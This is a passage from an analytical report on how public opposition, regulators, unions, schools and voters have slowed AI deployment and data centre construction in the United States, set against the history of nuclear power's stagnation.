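Some projects need several permissions in a row. In California, a robotaxi company needs the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve its driving and the state's utility commission to approve its passenger service. According to a filing by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, the DMV approved its expansion to areas including San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the filing on 14 August, almost nine months later. Waymo was responsible for some of that delay, since the safety plan it submitted was dated January. NYC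 DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* lists three approvals: permits from the state DMV and the city's transport department, and a taxi commission licence for anyone carrying paying passengers.

Legislatures are slower, but they can restrict almost anything, including software. Lewis (2026), in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*, reports that New York's governor signed a law this year limiting the AI chatbot features available to children.

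Courts and state attorneys general can intervene directly in AI training, but only when a law has been broken; public opposition is not enough. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled on a suit that authors had brought against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the suit, which made training more expensive but did not stop the company from training models.

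The durations below are typical ones, not legal maximums.

| Veto point | Who decides | How long it can hold things up | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning boards and councils | Local officials, sometimes voters | Six months to a year for a moratorium; indefinitely for a ban | Data centres, and so both training and public deployment |
| Utility commissions | State commissioners, along with the power companies they supervise | Months to years | Data centres; in California, also robotaxi services |
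| State permits | Agencies such as a DMV or an environmental regulator | Until the agency is satisfied | Robotaxis and data centres |
| Legislatures | Elected members and the governor | A session if they do nothing; until repeal if they pass a ban | Potentially everything, but mostly public deployment so far |
| Courts and attorneys general | Judges, once someone sues | Days for an emergency order; years for a final ruling | Anything unlawful, including the use of training data |
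| Employers and unions | Managers, and union members at contract time | The life of a contract, often three or four years | Deployment in that workplace |
| Schools | Mayors, school boards and chancellors | A school year, renewable | Deployment to students and purchases of software |
| Buyers | Customers and purchasing departments | As long as they like, but only for themselves | Public deployment, and the revenue that pays for research |

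None of these gives the public a direct say over how a laboratory uses its own models internally. A legislature could restrict internal use, and a shortage of data centres could limit it, but a laboratory can use a model for its own research without anyone having to hold a hearing first.

### Robotaxis in California

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California, but kept its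 cars running on ordinary streets.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than that of human drivers. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 News' *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

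But a fleet can crash rarely on average and still have one dangerous fault. Because the cars share software, a fault that sends one into a construction site may well affect the others, and the road workers there never chose to take part. The averages may also be a poor guide to freeway safety, since Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of the 15 areas it serves.

The DMV would probably have issued the order even if nobody had complained, so it looks more like an example of safety regulation than of public refusal. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson who attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which evidently did not work. The department limited its order to freeways and will lift it once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

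The DMV also doesn't seem hostile to driverless vehicles in general. In 2026 it approved testing of driverless heavy trucks, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports. Unions had spent years trying to keep these trucks off California's roads. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* credits the unions with part of the delay, though the governor vetoed at least one of the bills they supported.

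Public anger may still have sped up the freeway order. Video of the encounter on Interstate 280 spread widely before the order became public on 17 November, but the order had already been in force for six days by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the video influenced it. The DMV's response to Waymo's fixes will be better evidence. If the DMV accepts them on technical grounds and reopens the freeways, this was ordinary safety regulation. Lost consent would be the more likely explanation if the ban stays even though the fixes work.

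A safety order can also do lasting damage to a company. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper. The state acted in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi service the following year.

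### Robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts

New York City did not renew Waymo's testing permits when they expired on 31 March 2026, though the city's transport department reported no collisions. Waymo had tested eight cars there since August 2025, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Vital City, an urban policy journal, concluded that Waymo "passed the road test but failed the politics". West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* quotes a department spokesperson who called public safety the top priority for testing, but added that policy decisions "will center workers and their well-being". The Transport Workers Union had been calling for an end to the tests, according to its *Transportation Technology Newsletter*.

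Waymo also lost at the state level. In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan after an outcry (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Waymo had spent $1.1 million lobbying state officials in the first half of the year (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Uber and a group it funds spent far more and got most of the insurance changes they wanted. The comparison suggests that money can help a company in Albany, but Uber was not asking legislators to approve something that could replace its drivers.

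Better safety evidence seems to have changed few minds. In July, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, published a study that rated Waymo's cars less safe than the city's taxis and other hired cars. The researchers retracted it after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The corrected version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Schwartz accepted that the cars would probably be safer than human drivers but still worried about how they would behave once ten companies were competing. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, objected to "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all", which a lower crash rate does not address.

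Drivers had a similar success in Massachusetts. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Boston Globe report that the governor's office dropped a clause to legalise driverless ride-hailing after meeting labour leaders. The leaders included some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers.

These refusals came from an organised trade, and it isn't obvious that the public was refusing too. Drivers know what they stand to lose, while most of the passengers who might gain have never ridden in a robotaxi and have no union to represent them. Where the law already forbids a service, an organised trade only has to keep politicians from changing it. California's truck unions had a harder task because they needed new restrictions, which the governor could veto.

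### Schools in New York and Los Angeles

New York City's schools went from cautiously allowing AI to broadly banning it in about six months, without a new statute or a court case. In March 2026, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, issued "traffic light" guidance that gave student use of AI a yellow light, meaning teachers should be careful with it. Many parents found this vague, and thousands of people signed a petition for a moratorium. Before the summer break, Samuels promised to rethink the policy and told principals to stop buying software until the new rules were ready (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*).

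The result, which the city announced on 2 September, was a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. It covers about two-thirds of the school system's students, or nearly 600,000 according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). Older students may use AI for limited purposes such as learning how it works. Gould lists exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English, coding assignments and robotics.

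Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write some messages, but not to grade work or decide which students move up a year. The city banned the use that worried parents most but still allows much of the use they don't see.

Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI use for students of all ages, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) links New York's decision to a growing national movement against AI and screen time in schools.

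Public pressure probably explains more of New York's ban than of California's freeway order, since Samuels changed course after hearing from parents. But the ban may do little to slow AI. A school district cannot stop students from using chatbots at home, and developers can keep training models whether or not twelve-year-olds use them in class. The freeze on software purchases may have mattered more to the companies that sell to schools. The refusal could also be short-lived. New York's schools banned the technology under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, and allowed it again before he left office.

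### What Hollywood's actors won

Actors obtained limits on AI through a strike that lasted nearly four months in 2023. Under the contract that ended it, a studio needs an actor's consent to create a digital replica of them and has to give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the replica performs scenes in the production that hired the actor, the studio generally owes the actor pay for the days they would have worked. The union cannot refuse a synthetic performer, one that resembles no identifiable actor, but the studio has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment.

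The next round was much quieter. SAG-AFTRA's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026), reports that members ratified a new television and film contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, and lists "more AI protections" among the gains. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that union leaders described these as protections against synthetic actors. Only about 19% of eligible members voted, which could reflect contentment or indifference. Hollywood's writers had approved their own contract in April, and the actors ratified new agreements for television animation in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

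The studios wanted stability, so they asked for a four-year contract instead of the usual three years, and the actors' union agreed once the studios offered enough in return. The deal seems to set conditions on the use of AI rather than block it. The studios can plan until 2030 without much fear of a strike over AI, and the actors have rules about when a replica requires consent and payment. The contract doesn't bind the laboratories that build video models or producers who make films without union actors.

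Few other American workers could get even this much, because only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Elsewhere, managers usually make the decision.

### Visible and invisible uses

A robotaxi company in New York needs three separate permissions, and anyone on the pavement can film its cars. An insurer that wants AI to sort its claims can often sign a contract with a supplier, and its customers may never find out. If they do, getting a court or regulator to step in would normally require them to show that the software broke a law, such as one against discrimination. They could also change insurers, but that does little if the new insurer uses the same software.

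*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, connects two complaints about who controls AI. Companies often consult residents near data centres and then ignore what they say, and a handful of firms make the decisions about the most advanced models with little outside oversight. The institute attributes both to the same failure of governance. But residents whom a developer ignores can still vote out the council, while someone worried about a laboratory's next model has no comparable local body to appeal to.

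One exception to this pattern came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority's objections included how OpenAI had collected training data. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices and age checks. A regulator with the right powers can therefore stop software faster than most zoning boards can stop a building, but the Italian authority needed a privacy law to do so.

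This unevenness could change which kinds of AI spread, even if it has little effect on the total. A company that faces years of hearings over robotaxis has a reason to work on office software instead, which needs no hearing. A count of blocked vehicles or buildings would then overstate how much the public had slowed AI as a whole. People who are angry about AI in general may also take their anger to whichever hearing they can find, often one about a data centre. That probably explains only part of the opposition, since most people who gave Gallup their reasons mentioned resources, costs or local life, not AI itself.

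## How much data centre construction has opposition stopped?

Local opponents have stopped dozens of American data centres since 2024 and delayed many more. The amount of computing power lost as a result is far less certain. The organisations that keep count use different definitions, and some of the projects they list as blocked were revived within months at a nearby site.

### What a data centre needs from its neighbours

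A hyperscale data centre needs land, water, a great deal of electricity and, usually, a bigger grid connection than the area already has. Natelli Investments proposed one in Wake County, North Carolina, on a campus of about 190 acres, with six buildings about 70 feet tall and a demand of 250 megawatts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). An online commentary, Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*, equates one gigawatt with about 750,000 American homes, so this campus would have drawn as much power as nearly 190,000 homes.

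A developer who buys farmland usually needs local officials to rezone it, which gives neighbours their first chance to object. The power connection may give them another. In Fairfax County, Virginia, opponents of a data centre called Plaza 500 failed to stop the county's board from giving it initial approval, so they then opposed the substation and power lines it would need.

In some polls, higher electricity bills are voters' most common complaint about data centres. A large new customer can raise household bills by competing for power, which pushes up the wholesale price until someone builds more power plants, and by needing new lines and substations, whose cost the utility may spread over all its customers. But it can also lower bills, because the utility can spread the fixed costs of its existing grid over more sales.

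Most of the evidence that data centres raise electricity prices comes from forecasts. Rogelberg cites forecasts that data centre growth will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. If it made up half, the bill would rise by between 3% and about 15%. Past price rises are weaker evidence. Live in the Future cites a 30% increase in commercial electricity rates since 2020, but fuel prices and general inflation also raised rates in those years.

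Who pays for the grid upgrades depends on local rules. A Wake County resident told local media that the cost "doesn't go to the developer," which is partly true under many utilities' rules. Some states have begun to change these rules. *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists laws on large power users in Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho, all passed since 2025. The large technology companies also signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026, but it is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. Residents' worries about their bills are therefore reasonable wherever their state has not yet settled who pays.

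The complaint about water depends much more on location. Live in the Future puts the cooling needs of one hyperscale site at 20 to 30 million gallons a year. An average American household uses roughly 300 gallons a day, so 30 million gallons would supply about 270 homes for a year, a modest demand compared with the site's electricity use. Some sites use far more, especially those that cool by evaporating water in a hot climate, and even a modest amount matters where wells are already running low. Closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, reduces the problem but tends to use more electricity. Critics quoted in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) argue that even efficient systems can strain local supplies when a campus is big enough.

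Residents often have little information about a data centre's energy and water use beyond the developer's own estimates. According to NCSL, states only began in 2025 to introduce bills that would make operators report this use regularly. Complaints about noise, tall buildings and lost farmland are easier to judge, because residents can check them against the plans or visit a similar site.

### Blocked, delayed and cancelled

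Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, produces the most widely quoted counts. Its first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years to March 2025 and sets out its definitions:

- A project is **blocked** if officials refuse it for good or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition.
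- A project is **delayed** if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. This includes extra reviews, temporary refusals, lawsuits and redesigns.

If a developer gives up on one site and proposes something similar nearby, Data Center Watch treats the new proposal as a separate project. The original still counts as blocked, although the computing power may end up a few miles away.

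Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found 20 projects worth $98 billion blocked or delayed in three months. Its *Q1 2026* report put the figure at 75 projects worth about $130 billion, and TechSpot gives 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

Others count only projects that have ended. Heatmap found that local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), the 16 projects were worth $64 billion; local governments formally refused seven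 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

| Who counted | Period | What counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| Heatmap | All of 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
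| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The table's rows don't form a single series. Relae leaves out delays, so the drop from 45 projects to 16 between the last two rows doesn't mean that opposition weakened in the summer. The doubling in Relae's figures since 2025 also doesn't show that cancellations were still rising during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter alone, though it probably counted them differently.

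Data Center Watch's figures are hard to compare with each other. Its first report covered 28 states, but by 2026 it was following opposition groups in 49, so it would have found more disputes even if the actual number had stayed the same. A project that spends a year in court could also appear as delayed in several quarters, so adding up the quarterly figures could count it more than once.

The dollar values are even rougher. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the 2025 total as $152 billion in one place and "at least $156 billion" in another, and the higher figure covers only projects whose value is public. A few very large proposals can make up most of a quarter's total. The 20 projects of spring 2025 averaged $4.9 billion each, while the 75 of early 2026 averaged only $1.7 billion. Johnson's article says Relae has recorded a total of $271 million since 2024, which must be a mistake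 for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

The largest figure in circulation is 38 gigawatts of "stranded" capacity, which Live in the Future attributes to the investment research firm Bernstein and describes as North American capacity that opposition and regulation have frozen. But it also gives the stranded share as 11% and the worldwide pipeline as 338 gigawatts, and 11% of 338 is about 37. The 38 gigawatts therefore looks like a global figure, in which case the American part would be smaller. Live in the Future also says that the figure does not separate projects that opponents have ended from those that will move elsewhere. The figure is too uncertain to measure what the United States has lost.

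The effect of opposition is hard to isolate in all these counts. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies, since a project may also be waiting for power, permits or money. In Wake County, Natelli withdrew after months of protest but blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Those changes may have been a response to the protests, or the developer may have had other doubts about the site.

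SemiAnalysis raises a different objection to estimates of data centre delays. It says some analysts use an AI tool to collect press releases, then treat unfounded announcements of gigawatt-scale projects as real. SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has an interest in saying this, but the objection also applies to counts of blocked projects. Those counts overstate the effect of opposition if they include data centres that nobody was going to build.

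### What happened to the projects afterwards

Data Center Watch's first report lists all 16 projects by name, which makes it possible to see how they stood in March 2025.

| Position in March 2025 | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Ended, with no new plan for the site | Peculiar, Missouri; Chesterton, Indiana; Catlett Station, Virginia; Cascade Locks, Oregon | $3.3 billion |
| Withdrawn, then proposed again nearby or in a smaller form | Buckeye, Arizona; Richmond, Virginia | $14.5 billion |
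| Approved by a council or county board after a delay | Midlothian and Alexandria, Virginia; Fort Worth, Texas; Santa Clara, California | $4.0 billion |
| Still in dispute or dormant | Prince William, Culpeper, King George, Warrenton and Manassas, Virginia; Burns Harbor, Indiana | $42.7 billion, plus three of unknown value |

The six "blocked" projects were worth about $18 billion, but one accounted for $14 billion. The developer Tract withdrew its plan for land in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the site. In August it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support. In Richmond, DC Blox dropped its plan for a building of up to 195,000 square feet. Three months later it proposed one of 65,000 square feet, farther from houses and on land that needed no rezoning.

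Moving a project to another site didn't always avoid opposition. Provident Realty Advisors dropped its $1.3 billion plan for Chesterton in June 2024. It was also pursuing a site in neighbouring Burns Harbor, where it met the same kind of opposition and withdrew in October to rethink the design.

Four of the ten "delayed" projects had won approval from a council or county board by March 2025, although some still needed a site plan or a substation. They tended to be the smaller projects, and together made up less than a tenth of the delayed group's value. The Santa Clara project was delayed by five months, and its listed value of $79 million is the price the owner paid for the property, not a construction cost.

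A delayed project can also end up being stopped. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, the largest project on the list at $24.7 billion, was in court in March 2025. Live in the Future reports that the project has since ended because QTS, one of its two developers, withdrew its final appeal. Together with the four projects that had already ended, it accounts for $28 billion, a little over two-fifths of the original $64 billion.

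The sample is small and predates the worst of the backlash, and nine of the 16 projects were in Virginia, where opposition was unusually well organised. It does suggest that most of the computing power in the early headline figure was not permanently lost. Later projects may have done worse, since a developer looking for a second site in 2026 was more likely to find a moratorium there.

### What share of planned construction is this?

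Data Center Watch found that 66% of the protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025 were blocked or delayed. In the same quarter of 2026, blocked or delayed projects made up more than half of the large developments it had newly begun to track. These figures suggest how often opponents succeed once they have organised, but they are not shares of all planned projects, because a group that follows disputes will hear less about data centres that nobody disputes.

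A better measure would compare gigawatts cancelled with gigawatts planned. The 25 cancellations in 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. The sources for 2026 mostly give dollar values, which can be roughly converted to gigawatts. Live in the Future uses a midpoint of $10 billion per gigawatt, which matches the projects in Midlothian (300 megawatts for $3 billion) and Richmond (50 megawatts for $500 million). At that rate, Relae's $64 billion of cancellations comes to about 6.4 gigawatts in a single quarter.

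Whether 6.4 gigawatts is a lot depends on the comparison. The research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due to open in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). The cancellations equal 40% of that demand, 13% of the 50 gigawatts that the industry may add in 2027, and just over 1% of the requests waiting to join the Texas grid.

None of these comparisons is quite right, because the cancelled projects would have opened over several years and developers propose many more sites than they expect to build. In February, Sightline found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although a typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. Much of this delay had little to do with local opposition.

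Total construction kept growing despite the opposition. It reached record levels in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant, so customers would probably have taken more if it had existed. CBRE now lists local approvals alongside power as a constraint. Construction Dive reports that the number of planned projects in the Cleanview database tripled between March and August, but this probably overstates growth, because the number of operating data centres in the database more than doubled in the same five months. That is faster than data centres can be built, which suggests that Cleanview was mostly finding sites it had missed.

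The totals also leave out pauses that local governments adopt before any developer applies, because these cancel no project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new data centres for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, paused them until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although no developer had proposed a specific project. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. These measures leave developers rejected elsewhere with fewer places to go.

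### What happened when people voted

Voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026 by 13 November, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The exception appears to be Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the proposal would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing, among other things. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre the council had already cleared the way for, and the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres.

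On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer, letting the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm was already building (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Opponents had forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of two ordinances, one for equipment and one for land. Voters were deciding how to finance the project, not whether it could be built. If both Clarksville measures count, the year's tally becomes 46 of 49.

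Two more votes are due this month. Hollis, Maine, decides on 8 December whether to pause data centres of 2,500 square feet or more for 180 days, and Mandan, North Dakota, decides on 15 December whether to ban those that need 25 megawatts or more.

The lopsided record of 46 out of 49 comes from places that were not typical American towns. Somebody in each one cared enough to put the question on the ballot, usually because a developer had already arrived. The record leaves out opponents who failed to get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a campaign in Joplin, Missouri, that collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed, which may mean that fewer people objected there. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the law did not allow a referendum on the tax incentives at issue. The record also leaves out Mason, Michigan, where opponents won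 without a vote because the council repealed the disputed ordinance first.

The measures also varied in strength. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres outright. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates certain tax districts worth $10 million or more. Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* describes that vote as a response to unwanted construction, but the measure only made the next project harder to finance. Local refusal isn't always final. Fortune reports that Saline, Michigan, turned down a $16 billion data centre and that construction began there a few weeks later.

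### New York, Maine and the other states

A state can close far more land to data centres than any town can. Data Center Watch counted moratorium bills in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026. Only one governor, New York's Kathy Hochul, has imposed a statewide pause of this kind, and it was weaker than the one the legislature had passed.

The legislature's bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 on 4 June. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* describes its terms. Hochul had said that municipalities should decide the matter. On 14 July, instead of signing the bill, she issued Executive Order 62, which a member of her staff called the fastest way to act while negotiations continued. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, describes what the order covers.

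| | The legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre affected | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | New approvals of any kind from the state's environmental department | That department's discretionary environmental permits |
| For how long | One year from the governor's signature | Until the state completes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take up to a year |
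| What is exempt | Projects already under construction, and renewals of existing approvals | Applications already complete on 14 July, and data centres mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research |
| Lasting duties on developers | Public hearings, renewable energy targets and payments to host communities | None yet, but the state will advise towns on negotiating benefits |

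The order is looser than the bill because a project that needs only local permits can go ahead at any size. It is also less predictable because it has no fixed end date, so the pause will outlast the promised year if the study runs late. A weakness of the bill was that its pause would have ended after one year, while officials had 18 months to finish their study. Foley & Lardner points out that a developer who shrinks a project to just under 50 megawatts could still face the 20-megawatt threshold if Hochul and the legislature reach a compromise.

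New York had comparatively little to lose by imposing a pause. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that four hyperscale data centres were operating in the state, with applications pending for 39 more. The New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. Requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid were pending in May, but SemiAnalysis estimates that the pause order has delayed less than one gigawatt. Presumably most of the rest fell outside the order or had little chance of opening soon.

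Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium first, in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, LD 307. Live in the Future attributes the veto to a dispute over an exception for one $550 million project. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, links the veto to a wider turn towards local ballot measures, and December's vote in Hollis is an example in Maine. A moratorium bill in Oklahoma also failed.

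### Proposals in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium on data centre construction that would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. New York's order, by contrast, pauses permits only until the state has studied the effects of data centres on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Better grid rules or cooling systems would not be enough to end the federal moratorium, because Congress would also have to agree on how to govern AI itself. Congress has found that very hard, so the moratorium could last for years.

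The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. President Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto, and his administration has been trying to speed up construction.

The November elections have so far led to more statements than decisions, and most newly elected governors and the new Congress don't start work until January. In late November, some leading Democrats in the incoming House urged a national moratorium, according to an Alabama Reflector story listed alongside McLaren's article. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for House debates, called for "an immediate change to the status quo". A new governor could act sooner than Congress, since Hochul needed only an executive order to stop permits in New York.

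## Did public opposition end the growth of nuclear power?

Writers who warn that a frightened public could hold back AI often cite the long stagnation of nuclear power. The Tony Blair Institute attributes that stagnation partly to public anxiety after accidents, and adds that AI "has not had an equivalent moment".

Public opposition explains the end of nuclear power's growth much better in some countries than in others. Austrian voters kept a finished reactor from starting, and German governments closed working reactors. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, when most voters still accepted nuclear power and four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Opposition in the United States mostly slowed construction and raised its cost.

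Delay is especially harmful to a nuclear plant. The fuel is cheap and construction is very expensive, so the owner pays interest on billions of dollars for years before it can sell any electricity.

### What had stopped before Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, but only four in 1975. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists the orders for each year.

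| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 88 | 0 | 59 |
| 1971–1973 | 101 | 7 | 26 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1983 | 0 | 54 | 2 |
| 1984–2003 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Utilities had already made 53 of their 124 reactor cancellations (43%) by the end of 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, put the share at 40% and argue that the industry was in serious economic trouble before the accident.

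Much of that trouble came from slower growth in electricity demand. Koomey and Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that American consumption grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. Suppose a utility was planning ten years ahead in 1973, when its customers needed 10 gigawatts at the busiest hour. At 7% growth they would need 19.7 gigawatts in 1983, but at 3% only 13.4. The difference is about the output of six large reactors.

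Utilities normally aim to have 15–20% more generating capacity than their customers need at peak times. That margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Interest rates also climbed to around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made borrowing to build a reactor very expensive. The industry had made its problems worse by starting construction on many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

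Regulators kept approving reactors during this collapse. From 1975 to 1978 they issued 46 construction permits, while utilities ordered 13 reactors. If permits had been the binding constraint, utilities would have wanted more of them, but they were cancelling projects instead. The comparison is imperfect. Many of the permits were for reactors ordered years earlier, and some utilities may have avoided new orders because they expected lawsuits, but the figures still don't suggest a shortage of permits.

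Public opinion had not turned against nuclear power by then either. In 1976, seven states voted on measures to restrict it, and all seven rejected them, California by about two to one. California's legislature nonetheless passed a law that year blocking new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste.

Organised opponents were already having some effect through the courts. In 1971, a group fighting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a federal ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to rewrite its rules. According to Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the change affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing. He also cites a count showing that federal guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A small group could therefore raise costs across the industry while most of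 the public was content for construction to continue.

Others give the accident a much larger role. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned opinion against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the halt to the delays and soaring costs that followed the accident. The accident cannot explain why orders collapsed in 1975, but it could explain why they never recovered. It may also have caused some of the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards, although utilities had ordered many of the cancelled reactors in the early 1970s to meet demand that never arrived.

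Even without the accident, a recovery in the early 1980s looks unlikely, because utilities had too many power stations and borrowing was expensive. The later decades are less certain. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* says that no construction started between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas looked cheaper and earlier projects had run late. The association represents the nuclear industry, so one might have expected it to blame protesters more.

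Existing projects continued despite the accident. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%. Output alone therefore would not have shown that the boom had ended until more than a decade later.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

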